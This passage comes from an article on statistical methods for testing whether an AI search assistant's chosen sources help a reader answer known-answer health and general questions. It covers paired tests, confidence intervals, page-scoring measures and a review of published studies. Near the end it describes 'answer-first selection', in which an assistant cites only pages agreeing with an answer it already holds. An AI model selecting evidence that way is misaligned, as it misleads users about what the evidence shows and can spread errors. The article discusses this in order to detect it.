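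Weak models have less knowledge to fall back on, but they may misread the sources. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, the small model Mistral-7B scored 75.7% without sources and between 68.6% and 72.3% with them, depending on the collection it searched. The choice of model generally mattered more than the choice of sources. Poor passages may have caused some of the drop, so a lower score doesn't prove that the model misread its sources.

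Giving the reader the page that the answer key is based on helps separate these explanations. When Chen and colleagues supplied all the evidence pages for each BrowseComp-Plus question, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%. Qwen3-32B failed about 6% of the questions because the pages were too long for it to take in. If a reader fails even with the right page, its answer can't be used to tell whether an assistant found that page. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues ran a similar check on GPT-6.1 Sol with web access switched off, and it corrected 32 of the 34 answers it had got wrong when it searched for sources itself.

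A reader model from the assistant's own family may share its biases. If Gemini chose a page because it found the argument convincing, another Gemini model may well find it convincing too, whether or not the argument is right. The closest evidence concerns models that judge writing. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) describes self-preference bias, in which these models favour their own responses. However, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own. If that extends to web pages, switching to another company's model would not remove the bias, and the test would need human readers to detect it.

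People are also the readers who matter most, because they use the assistant. They are expensive, and they remember what they have read, so one person can't answer the same question from both source sets. The usual solution is to randomly assign each person the assistant's pages for half the questions and the baseline's for the other half, so that they see each question only once. With 200 questions, five people per source set and five minutes per answer, this takes about 167 hours of their time. A random sample of 50 questions would take about 42.

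The test needs at least two dissimilar readers. A sensible pair is a strong model from a different company than the assistant's and a smaller model that knows few of the answers but can find them when given the right page. Similarly, *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) used three models of different sizes from three developers, after checking that none could answer the questions from memory. Two similar models add less. In *Wontopos Tablet 2*, a company's report on its own memory-search product, Kim (2026) found that changing only the reader moved one benchmark score by just 2.0 points. Human readers are worth adding if the budget allows.

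Readers should not know which assistant supplied the pages. Testers should remove labels such as "ChatGPT's sources" and any tags in web addresses that identify the assistant, and should start a new session for each model run. Readers should have no web access, and all of them should get the same instructions. Those instructions should let them answer that the pages don't settle the question, because forcing a yes or no would reward lucky guesses.

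If the readers disagree, their results should stay separate, because an average would hide the reason. On the antibiotics question, a strong model might answer "no" under all six conditions, while someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds might answer "yes" after reading the search engine's pages and "no" after reading the assistant's. The assistant's choice of sources would then have changed only the person's answer.

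## Measuring the gain in correct answers

Suppose a reader answers 400 questions twice, getting 272 right (68%) with the baseline's sources and 296 right (74%) with the assistant's. The accuracy gain is 6 percentage points. To judge whether that is more than luck, testers also need to know how many questions the reader got right with only one of the two sets of sources.

### Counting the answers that changed

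| | Right with baseline's sources | Not right with baseline's sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with assistant's sources | 244 | 52 | 296 |
| Not right with assistant's sources | 28 | 76 | 104 |
| Total | 272 | 128 | 400 |

The reader did equally well from both sets on 320 questions, so these don't favour either set. The gain comes from the other 80:

gain = (52 − 28) / 400 = 24 / 400 = 6 points

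The 52 and the 28 are worth reporting as well as the difference. An assistant whose sources corrected 24 answers and spoiled none would also gain 6 points, but the one in the example lost the reader 28 correct answers that an ordinary search would have supplied. Those 28 questions are a good place to look for bias.

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 80 questions on which the results differed. If the two source sets were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour one set as the other, like a coin toss. The difference between heads and tails in 80 tosses has a standard deviation of √80, or about 8.9. The test divides the observed difference by this figure:

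z = (52 − 28) / √(52 + 28) = 24 / √80 ≈ 2.7

A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time, well below the conventional 5% threshold.

When few answers change, the result can depend on which version of the test is used. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions on samples of up to 100 pairs, found the "exact" version too conservative, and recommended a variant called mid-p. In one of their medical examples, 16 patients changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The exact version gave a p-value of 0.053, just above the 5% threshold, while mid-p gave 0.035. With 80 changed answers, all the versions lead to the same conclusion.

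### How large the gain could be

A confidence interval is more informative than a test of whether the gain is zero. To calculate one, testers score each question +1 if only the assistant's sources led to a correct answer, −1 if only the baseline's did, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain, 0.06. The variance is the average squared score minus the square of the average:

variance = 80/400 − 0.06² = 0.1964

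standard error = √(0.1964 / 400) ≈ 0.022, or 2.2 points

The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.7 to 10.3 points. The assistant's sources were probably better on questions like these, but the advantage could be small or large.

An analyst who had only the two percentages would have to treat them as results from separate groups of questions. The standard error would then be

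√(0.68 × 0.32 / 400 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 400) ≈ 0.032, or 3.2 points

and the interval would run from −0.3 to 12.3. It includes zero, so the same answers would look inconclusive. The unpaired calculation allows for the possibility that one group of questions happened to be easier, which can't happen here because both source sets faced the same questions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction in uncertainty "free" because it takes no extra data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons between language models and found that the unpaired method typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as the paired method. In the 400-question example, the ratio is 2.1.

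This comparison also works with human readers who see each question only once. If four of five people answer a question correctly from the assistant's pages and two of five others do so from the baseline's, the question scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. McNemar's test doesn't apply to these fractions, but the confidence interval can still be calculated from the ordinary variance of the scores.

All these intervals treat the questions as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. They don't allow for any difference between that pool and the kinds of question the testers left out.

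### Repeated answers and related questions

A language model may answer "no" to the antibiotics question on one run and "yes" on the next, even with the same pages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from which questions were picked. Having the reader answer each question several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise, but only more questions can reduce data noise.

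Averaging can still help a lot, because prediction noise is often the larger of the two kinds of noise once the comparison is paired. Wang gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach the 5% threshold. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

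Each extra run helps less than the one before. In one of Miller's worked examples, two answers per question cut the variance of a single score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises against removing the noise by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and may turn prediction noise into differences between questions, which averaging repeated answers can't remove.

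If the reader answers all 400 questions five times from each set, testers should average the five answers to each question first and then calculate the interval from the 400 scores. Treating the results as 2,000 pairs would make the margin of error appear to shrink from 4.3 points to 1.9, although the test still covers only 400 questions. Rerunning the reader also doesn't capture variation in the assistant's search. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews' sources differ noticeably between runs, so some of the repetitions should start with a new search.

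The bootstrap is another way to get an interval. A program draws 400 questions at random from the original 400, allowing repeats, and calculates the gain on that sample. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must take a question together with all its answers from both sets, or the pairing is lost. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average. It is more useful for quantities without a convenient formula, such as the share of the possible improvement that a source set delivers.

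Both methods give intervals that are too narrow when questions come in related groups. Masanneck and colleagues, for example, wrote ten questions from each neurology guideline, and an assistant that finds the guideline may get several of them right at once. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of questions per group and r is the correlation between the scores of questions in the same group. Suppose the 400 questions came from 40 guidelines, ten from each, with a correlation of 0.1. The variance would be 1.9 times as large, and the interval would stretch from almost exactly zero to 12 points. For a bootstrap, the program should draw whole guidelines instead of single questions.

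The correction can be far larger than this. Kotawala compared neighbouring models on a leaderboard based on MMLU-Pro, a question set covering 14 subjects. One comparison seemed to need only 432 questions, but the gap between the two models was concentrated in certain subjects. Correcting for this raised Kotawala's estimate to 13,621 questions.

### How many questions the test needs

Testers can estimate the number of questions in advance:

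n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gain²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of the chosen size. With the variance from the example, detecting a true gain of 6 points takes about 430 questions, so 400 is slightly too few. If the results still differed on a fifth of the questions, detecting a 3-point gain would take about 1,740. A test with 100 questions could reliably detect only gains of at least 12 or 13 points.

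The share of questions on which the results differ matters as much as the total number of questions. If that share were a tenth instead of a fifth, about 210 questions would be enough to detect a gain of 6 points. A pilot with 50 or 100 questions gives a rough estimate of the share.

Standard sample-size calculators can mislead here because many are designed for separate groups. Kotawala shows that the seemingly natural way to adjust the output of three common tools for pairing gives about half the correct sample size. In the example, that would be roughly 215 questions instead of 430.

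More comparisons also raise the risk of a false alarm. The six conditions described earlier allow 15 pairwise comparisons. If testers ran all 15 and divided the 5% threshold equally among them, each would need a p-value below 0.0033, and the example's 0.007 would no longer be significant. They can avoid this by naming the comparison between the assistant and the baseline as the main one before seeing any results. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) describes a single model that handles any number of conditions while keeping the pairing by question.

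### Splitting the gain into additions and omissions

An assistant can improve on a search engine by adding helpful pages or by leaving out misleading ones. The union run, in which the reader gets every page from both sets, helps separate the two. Suppose the reader scores 71% with the union:

| Step | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's pages, then add the assistant's extra pages | 68% → 71% | +3 from additions |
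| All the pages, then remove those the assistant left out | 71% → 74% | +3 from omissions |

Half the gain would then come from what the assistant added and half from what it left out. In the antibiotics example, it might have added a summary of clinical trials and left out a clinic's page promoting antibiotics for colds.

Experimental evidence suggests that omissions can matter this much. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six language models one passage containing the answer and four that did not. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when those four were strongly distracting than when they were weakly distracting.

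The split depends on the order of the steps, however. Testers could instead start from the baseline's pages, remove those the assistant left out, which gives the shared-pages run, and then add the assistant's extra pages. If the reader scores 66% with the shared pages, the omissions lower the score by 2 points (68 to 66) and the additions raise it by 8 (66 to 74). The total gain is still 6, but the omissions now look harmful. This can easily happen, because a page that supplies the answer when little else is available may only distract the reader once a better page is present.

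Neither order is more correct, so it makes sense to report both. If a single figure is needed, the average is reasonable. Here, that gives 5.5 points from additions and 0.5 from omissions.

In the antibiotics example, the union is also three pages longer than the assistant's set, so removing any three pages might have helped. Testers can check this by giving the reader the assistant's five pages plus three random lower-ranked results. If accuracy again falls from 74% to 71%, the omissions probably helped because they left the reader with less to read.

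Each part of the gain is also less certain than the total. If the baseline and union results differ on 15% of the 400 questions, the 3-point effect of the additions has an interval of about −0.8 to 6.8 points. Testers would need many more questions to be confident that the additions helped.

### Marking "I can't tell" separately from wrong answers

The calculations so far count a refusal to answer as not right, the same as a wrong answer. For someone deciding whether to take antibiotics, "these pages don't settle it" is much less harmful than a confident "yes". Two assistants with the same 6-point gain can differ greatly in this respect:

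| Sources from | Right | Can't tell | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 272 | 40 | 88 |
| Assistant A | 296 | 64 | 40 |
| Assistant B | 296 | 4 | 100 |

Assistant A's sources cut the number of wrong answers by more than half, while Assistant B's sources increased it. The accuracy gain alone would not show this difference.

Trappolini and colleagues saw a similar pattern. They retrieved 25 passages per question and chose the best five in two ways, first by whether a passage contained the answer, and then by a score that also penalised distracting passages. With the second method, Llama 70B's correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%, but its wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%.

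Some tests combine the three outcomes into one score. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) studied a telecommunications company's question-answering system. Human markers used a five-point scale, giving 3 points for "I don't know" when an answer was available and 2 for a factually incorrect answer. How much worse a wrong answer is than "I don't know" depends on the subject, so a scale suited to customer service may not suit medicine. Publishing all three counts lets others apply their own weights. Testers can also run McNemar's test on wrong answers alone by counting the questions that the reader got wrong with only one of the two sets.

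### Scoring one page at a time

Testers may also want to know which pages produced the gain. One approach is to give the reader each page on its own and mark the answer. Salemi (2024), in *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced this method under the name eRAG. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means having a language model answer from documents that a search has found. The score of document d for question q is

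G_q[d] = E(M(q, {d}), y)

Here M is the reader (which sees only the question and that one document), y is the accepted answer, and E is the marking rule. With right-or-wrong marking, each page scores 1 or 0. If three of the assistant's five pages about colds lead the reader to answer correctly, the set averages 0.6.

The usual alternative is to ask people whether each page is relevant. Salemi compared these human labels and eRAG's scores with the quality of the answers that a model produced from 50 passages at once, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Across five datasets, tau ranged from 0.007 to 0.216 for the human labels and from about 0.30 to 0.64 for eRAG.

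This result supports judging sources by the answers they yield, but it probably understates the value of human judgement. The people had labelled whole Wikipedia pages, and Salemi then counted every 100-word passage from a relevant page as relevant, even if it contained nothing useful. Checking whether a passage contained the accepted answer did better, at 0.22 to 0.41. Brabant's study found a similar pattern. On its 96 questions, the human scores for the answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with whether the search had found the right document, but 0.35 with whether it had found the exact words needed.

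Brabant also warns that easy questions can inflate such correlations. Easy questions get better answers, so a measure that only detected how easy a question was would correlate with the answer scores, even though it would give every system the same score. The accuracy gain avoids this problem because it compares both source sets on the same questions.

eRAG gives a page 0 whether it leaves the reader unsure or persuades it of something false. Trappolini and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called UDCG (Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain), which treats the two cases differently. It first gives each page a utility:

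u = R × (1 − probability that the reader declines to answer)

R is +1 if the page contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. A clear, correct page scores close to +1, an irrelevant page that the reader ignores scores close to 0, and a misleading page that prompts a confident answer scores close to −1. The score for a set of k pages is

UDCG = σ((sum of positive utilities)/k + γ × (sum of negative utilities)/k)

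The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and γ sets the weight of distraction. Trappolini and colleagues found that γ = 1/3 worked well.

Suppose two of the search engine's five pages contain the answer, with utilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other three have utilities of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.1. The positive part is 1.7/5 = 0.34 and the negative part is −1.5/5 × 1/3 = −0.10, so the set scores σ(0.24) ≈ 0.56. If the assistant keeps the two good pages and replaces the others with three harmless ones at −0.1 each, its set scores σ(0.32) ≈ 0.58. Both sets would score two out of five on a simple count of relevant pages.

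Across five question sets and six models, UDCG predicted answer quality better than nDCG, a standard search measure that rewards relevant pages near the top of a list. Its correlation with answer quality was about 10 points higher on average. eRAG did poorly in the same experiments, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44. But Trappolini and colleagues scored its single-page answers by word overlap with the accepted answer, which they acknowledge is a weak guide to correctness, whereas Salemi had used exact matches for the question-answering sets. With a proper answer key, single-page answers can be marked as carefully as any others, so eRAG may not do poorly in such a test.

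UDCG also needs the reader's internal probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Testers could estimate them by asking the same question several times and counting how often the reader declines to answer.

### When pages help only in combination

Suppose the question is whether grapefruit juice can raise the level of a certain drug in the blood. One page explains that an enzyme breaks the drug down, and another explains that grapefruit blocks that enzyme. A reader with both pages can work out that the answer is yes. A careful reader with only one of them would say it can't tell, so eRAG would score each page 0. UDCG would also give each a utility of about 0, since neither contains the answer.

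Scoring pages one at a time can also make a set look too good. Five pages that repeat the same correct fact each score 1, though four of them add nothing. Salemi found that eRAG correlated less with answer quality as the number of documents grew, and attributed this to scoring each document alone when the model uses them all together. Trappolini and colleagues say they have not tested questions that require combining several pages.

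Coverage measures avoid this problem by scoring the set of pages as a whole. Testers list the facts that a full answer needs and check how many appear anywhere in the set. In the grapefruit example, each page would supply one of the two facts, so the set would score 100%. In *Beyond Relevance*, Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested whether such measures predict the quality of reports written by language models. They combined 15 search systems with up to four ways of writing a report, and measured the share of required facts that each report included with a suitable citation.

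Their results are more favourable to conventional search evaluation than Salemi's. A coverage measure that gives less credit for repeated facts correlated with the content of the reports at 0.26 to 0.56. Ordinary relevance labels showed almost no correlation on complex requests (−0.02 to 0.14), but did reasonably well on short questions (0.29 to 0.35). Testers can therefore predict something about the answers without running the reader, if they check for particular facts and not just general relevance.

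Samuel and colleagues measured how complete long reports were, and a complete set of sources may still include a page that misleads the reader, so their evidence doesn't show that coverage predicts accuracy on settled questions. Coverage also predicted completeness less well when the report-writing system did more of its own searching. Using each search system's average results on the complex requests, the correlation was 0.81 for a report-writing system that searched once and 0.29 for one that searched repeatedly to fill gaps. Many assistants work more like the one that searched repeatedly, which is a reason to test the pages they finally choose as well as the search tool.

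Removing one page at a time and rerunning the reader is another way to find combinations. In the grapefruit example, removing either page would turn a correct answer into "can't tell", so both would count as necessary. This fails when pages duplicate each other, because removing one copy changes nothing and both copies then look useless. Trying every combination of the five pages detects both combinations and duplicates, but it takes 32 runs per question, or 12,800 for one source set across 400 questions. That is practical with a small model but not with human readers. Testing only the 80 questions on which the two source sets led to different results would take fewer runs.

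## What source comparisons on known-answer questions have found

Researchers have run most parts of this test separately. Some gave people or models different sources and counted correct answers. Others compared an assistant's sources with ordinary search results but didn't have a reader answer questions using each set. One experiment with specially trained search agents comes close to the full test.

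### How far search results can change people's answers

Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked people ten questions such as "Do insoles help back pain?" and took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews. For each question, a participant saw either no search results or a page of ten. On some pages eight of the ten results were correct, and on others eight were incorrect. Participants could answer that the treatment helps, that it doesn't, or that they were unsure.

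| Search results shown | Right | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| None | 43% | 20% | 37% |
| Mostly incorrect | 23% | 38% | 39% |

Participants' accuracy was 42 points higher with mostly correct results than with mostly incorrect ones. They also did much worse with mostly incorrect results than with none, so a bad set of sources can be more harmful than none. Participants who said they knew more about the topic were less affected by the incorrect results.

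Each participant went through every condition but saw each question only once, much as human readers would in a test of an assistant's sources. Unlike in such a test, the researchers chose the pages by whether they were correct. An assistant and a search engine will rarely differ by as much as eight correct pages to two, so the accuracy gain in a real test should be much smaller than 42 points.

In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) had 261 people search the web and then answer one of three yes-or-no health questions whose correct answers came from Cochrane. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group also saw an AI overview that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. Accuracy was 65.9% in the first group and 43.2% in the second, yet the two groups were about equally confident in their answers. A third group saw the wrong overview but also had a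 chatbot that coached them in checking sources. Their accuracy was 52.2%, which was not significantly different from that of the group with ordinary results.

The overview was an answer rather than a source, so this isn't a replication of the 2017 study. But it shows why testers need to remove an assistant's own summary before giving a reader the pages it chose. The wrong overview lowered accuracy by 23 points even though ordinary results were still available below it. It also seems to have discouraged people from looking further, since 64% of those who saw it opened at least one result, compared with 85% of those who had only ordinary results.

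Both studies also found that people lean towards "yes". In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, 89% of participants correctly said that melatonin helps with jet lag. Only 42% correctly said that antioxidants don't help with female infertility, and 33% that traction doesn't help with low back pain. Result descriptions that gave only a "yes" answer were about twice as common as those that gave only a "no". When people first clicked on one of these two kinds of result, they chose a "yes" 97% of the time.

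If most of the treatments in a test work, an assistant could appear to choose sources well just because it cites more pages that say "yes". Testers can guard against this by including equal numbers of questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no", and reporting the accuracy gain for each group.

### What happens when models receive sources

Language models can often answer the test questions correctly without sources, so sources have less room to help. *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2025) used 150 questions from the TREC Health Misinformation Track. Between 50% and 70% of search results gave the right answer, while language models without sources answered about 80% correctly.

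A page that gave no clear answer counted as a failure, which lowered the search engines' figures. Among the pages that did answer, 80% to 90% were right. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also simulated two kinds of user. One accepted the first answer in the results, while the other read on until three pages had answered and took the majority view. The second user inspected about three times as many pages but made no better decisions. An assistant may therefore gain little from citing more pages than a search engine user would read.

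The researchers then gave passages from Google's top five results to five models, one passage at a time. On the 2020 questions, which were about COVID-19, four of the five models did worse with the passages than without them. On the other two sets, the passages tended to help, particularly the weakest model. An early version of GPT-3 went from 36% to more than 70% on the 2021 questions under one set of instructions.

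Most of these differences were not statistically significant, as expected with 50 questions per set. If a fifth of the answers changed, a test of that size could reliably detect only gains of about 17 points or more. All five models are now old, and current ones probably depend less on the passages.

In a further experiment, the models received three passages at once. They almost never failed when all three gave the right answer, and accuracy dropped sharply when all three were wrong. The drop may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions, because those that every model got wrong without sources were also hard for search engines. In the 2022 set, on average only 4% of the top ten results for those questions gave the right answer, compared with 60% across all questions. A model that received three wrong passages was therefore often answering a question it would have got wrong anyway.

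In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking five newer models the same 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer, first without sources and then with five passages from the guideline. An AI judge that wasn't told which answers had sources rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5.

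| Model | Improvement in accuracy rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.58 to 1.30 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.86 | 0.50 to 1.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.72 | 0.36 to 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.36 | −0.01 to 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | −0.07 to 0.66 |

The three weaker models improved clearly, while the improvements for DeepSeek and GPT-5 could be due to chance. These two already scored close to the maximum without sources, so they had less room to improve.

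The passages still helped the strong models by reducing the share of answers that the judge flagged for making up details or contradicting established knowledge. That share fell from 28% to 4% for GPT-5, and from 42% to 4% on average across all five models. A test with a strong reader could miss this benefit if it counted only correct answers, which is another reason to report wrong answers separately.

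This experiment compared answering with source passages to answering without them, and the answer key came from the same guideline as the passages. It therefore shows how well a reader can answer when given the right document, but not whether an assistant would have found that document.

Three surgeons also rated the answers, after the researchers had removed all citations. When asked to guess which answers had been written with the guideline, they were right 98.5% of the time. Markers who can tell where an answer came from may unintentionally favour one side. Short answers, such as "yes", "no" or "can't tell", give them much less to recognize.

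### What happens when the search itself changes

A test of an assistant has to deal with sources that the assistant found itself. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) did this with three models from the AI search company Perplexity. They reused the 130 questions that members of their group had written from American Academy of Neurology guidelines. Each model answered every question four times while searching the open web and four times while limited to two sites, the academy's site and its journals' site. Two neurologists marked the answers without knowing which kind of search had produced them.

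| Perplexity model | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | 17.7 points |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | 7.9 points |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | 7.9 points |

The model, questions and marking were the same in both conditions, so the change in sources is the likely reason for the improvement. But people chose the two sites, and the models did worse with sources they found themselves on the open web. The experiment didn't include an ordinary search engine, so it can't show whether Perplexity's choices were better or worse than Google's.

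The comparison is also circular, because the answer key came from the organization behind both sites. Masanneck and colleagues also tested OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches only biomedical literature but isn't limited to the academy's publications. It answered 82.5% correctly, about the same as the two stronger Perplexity models on the open web. OpenEvidence may use a different model, so this result only hints that reputable medical sources in general were not enough to produce the full improvement.

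As in the guideline experiment, the weakest model, Sonar, was the most sensitive to its sources. When it cited at least one non-professional page, such as a blog or a news site, its odds of a higher rating were half as high. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro's ratings were not significantly related to the kinds of page it cited. The restriction also cut Sonar's wrong answers by about a third. The two stronger models gave nearly as many wrong answers as before, and improved mostly on answers that had been incomplete or slightly inaccurate.

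The search tool and the model can also affect each other. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined two versions of DeepSeek with two commercial search tools, Tavily and Gensee, and scored the quality of the pages each combination cited. The score combines eight ratings, including relevance, factual accuracy, freshness and site authority.

| Model | With Tavily | With Gensee |
|---|---|---|
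| DeepSeek, without reasoning | 70.1 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek, with reasoning | 75.8 | 74.1 |

Switching from Tavily to Gensee raised the simpler model's score by 5.9 points but lowered the reasoning model's by 1.7. In one shopping query that the researchers examined closely, the reasoning model detected that Tavily's results had missed some of the user's requirements and searched again, while the simpler model used the results it was given. Testing the search tool alone would not have revealed this difference between the models.

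These scores measure how good the pages look, not whether they lead to correct answers. One of the researchers works for GenseeAI, which makes the tool that did better with the simpler model. The paper gives no margins of error, and the 1.7-point difference may well be due to chance.

Jin and colleagues also conclude that the quality of sources strongly affects the quality of answers, but their evidence is thin. They compared the source scores of nine systems with how many HotpotQA questions each answered correctly. GPT-5 came first on both measures, with 18.3% of its answers correct. GPT-4o had the fourth-best sources but the worst answers, at 5.0%. The comparison used only 20 questions, so the gap between first and last place is fewer than three questions. Each system also used its own model to write answers, so better answers could come from a better model.

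### Whether credible sources go with accurate answers

In the largest comparison of an assistant's sources with ordinary search results, Agnoli and colleagues collected AI Overviews and Google's top five results for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors have listed what a good answer to each question should contain and avoid. Overviews appeared for 96% of the questions and cited 44% of the top five results.

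The ordinary results scored higher on four of six credibility measures, including whether a page came from a qualified author or a recognized institution, and whether it disclosed its funding. All the differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. Overviews cited commercial publishers such as WebMD more often, while the ordinary results included more pages from academic health systems and government health services.

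A language model then marked each Overview against the doctors' lists. On average, Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Where the doctors had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 22% of Overviews made at least one of them.

An Overview's combined score for accuracy and completeness was barely correlated with the credibility of the pages it cited (−0.05 with one set of credibility ratings and 0.10 with the other) or with the share of its statements that those pages supported (0.01). Overviews that cited nothing earned 40.4% of the points, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. One possible explanation is that pages were chosen to fit an answer the model already had.

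These results have other possible explanations. An automated checker decided whether a page supported a statement, and it agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements. Errors like these push a correlation towards zero, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger. Overviews without citations were also more common on high-risk questions, which tended to score well, and on complex questions, which tended to score worse than simple ones. The two averages could therefore hide an effect of citations, whether helpful or harmful.

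Agnoli and colleagues never changed an Overview's sources to see whether its answer would change, and they didn't have anyone answer the questions from the ordinary search results. A weak correlation between the credibility of pages and the accuracy of answers could occur whether changing the sources would improve accuracy a lot or not at all. For example, readers might answer more accurately from the Overviews' pages, despite their lower credibility ratings, if WebMD answers a question directly and a government page only touches on it.

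### The nearest thing to a full swap

In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave the same reader two competing sets of sources. They trained a small language model to write search queries, choose among the documents it found and decide when to stop. The reader, a separate model, then answered each question from the chosen documents. The search model's training reward, called Gain Beyond RAG, is calculated the same way as the accuracy gain.

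The baseline was the top results of a single search using the question's own words. The agent used the same search method and the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so its advantage had to come from its queries and its choice of documents.

They also took the documents that several other search agents had found and gave them to the same reader, Claude 3 Haiku. The scores below are averages over six sets of general-knowledge questions:

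| Source of the documents | Reader's accuracy | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline (top results) | 51.1% | – |
| Search-R1, smaller version | 46.1% | −5.0 points |
| Search-o1 | 53.3% | +2.2 points |
| IRCoT, larger version | 54.7% | +3.6 points |
| Search-R1, larger version | 57.8% | +6.7 points |
| s3 | 58.9% | +7.8 points |

An agent that searches repeatedly can evidently choose better or worse documents than a single search does. This reader model would have done better with the top results of a single search than with the documents chosen by the smaller version of Search-R1. With two other readers, s3's gain was 7.6 and 7.0 points, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on a particular reader model.

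s3 gained 2 to 4 points on the three question sets where a single fact is usually enough, and 12 to 13 points on the three that require combining facts from several documents. This difference makes sense because someone who needs two facts often has to find the first before knowing how to search for the second. A tester who used only single-fact questions could easily conclude that an assistant's way of searching adds little.

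Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline. When Claude 3 Haiku reasoned step by step with no documents, it scored 50.3%, less than a point below its score with the baseline's documents. The s3 agent could also pass up to nine documents to the reader, while the baseline in its training used three, so the reader may have benefited from the extra documents.

On five sets of medical questions, the choice of collection affected accuracy more than the choice of agent. With Wikipedia alone, the baseline scored 65.1% and the s3 agent scored 68.3%. When Jiang and colleagues added medical papers and textbooks, the baseline rose to 74.6% and s3 to 76.6%. Much of the baseline's improvement probably came from adding the kind of papers that some of the questions were written from. It rose by 25 points on PubMedQA, whose questions were written from such papers, but by less than 3 points on MedQA, which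 comes from medical licensing exams.

The experiment differs considerably from a test of ChatGPT or AI Overviews. Its agents searched fixed collections, which contain few of the advertisements and sales pages that an assistant has to sort through on the web. Wikipedia articles seldom support a wrong answer, so the agents mostly had to find information and rarely had to judge between conflicting claims. s3 had also been trained to maximize the quantity that the experiment measured, and as far as anyone outside the companies knows, consumer assistants have not.

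### What is still missing

No published study has come to light that runs the full swap on a deployed assistant such as ChatGPT, although one may exist.

Existing studies show that sources can change answers, but the large effects appeared when researchers deliberately supplied wrong information or used a weak model to read the sources. With a capable model and two reasonable sets of sources, a gain or loss of less than ten points seems more likely, and it could be close to zero on simple questions. The results for AI Overviews also suggest that credibility ratings can't replace the test, because they were a poor guide to which answers were accurate.

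Agnoli and colleagues' data may need the least extra work to become a full test. They could read at least one page from each side for 3,103 questions, and they have published their data and code. Someone could give both sets of pages to the same reader and mark the reader's answers against the doctors' lists. The HealthBench questions would need screening first, because many ask for advice that has no single right answer.

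## Separating good selection from answers the assistant already knew

The 6-point gain in the 400-question example could arise without the assistant weighing any evidence. Answer-first selection could produce it in four steps:

1. Someone asks whether antibiotics shorten a common cold. The assistant's model already has the answer "no" from its training.
2. The assistant searches for something like "why antibiotics don't work for colds".
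3. It cites pages that agree and passes over the clinic's page that doesn't.
4. The reader, who sees only the cited pages, answers "no" and gets the question right.

The reader did better with these pages, but the gain measures the model's memory, not its judgement of evidence. Searching for support for a remembered answer can also spread an error. A model trained on the early reports that ibuprofen might worsen COVID-19 could find pages that repeat the claim and give them to the reader. If the model knows most of the answers in a test, such failures will be too rare to cancel the gain.

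A reader that knows little has to depend on the pages it receives, but the assistant's memory can still influence which pages those are. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) used such a reader, choosing Qwen3-32B, which answered 18.6% of the questions correctly without sources, over DeepSeek, which answered 36.7%.

### Citations attached after the answer

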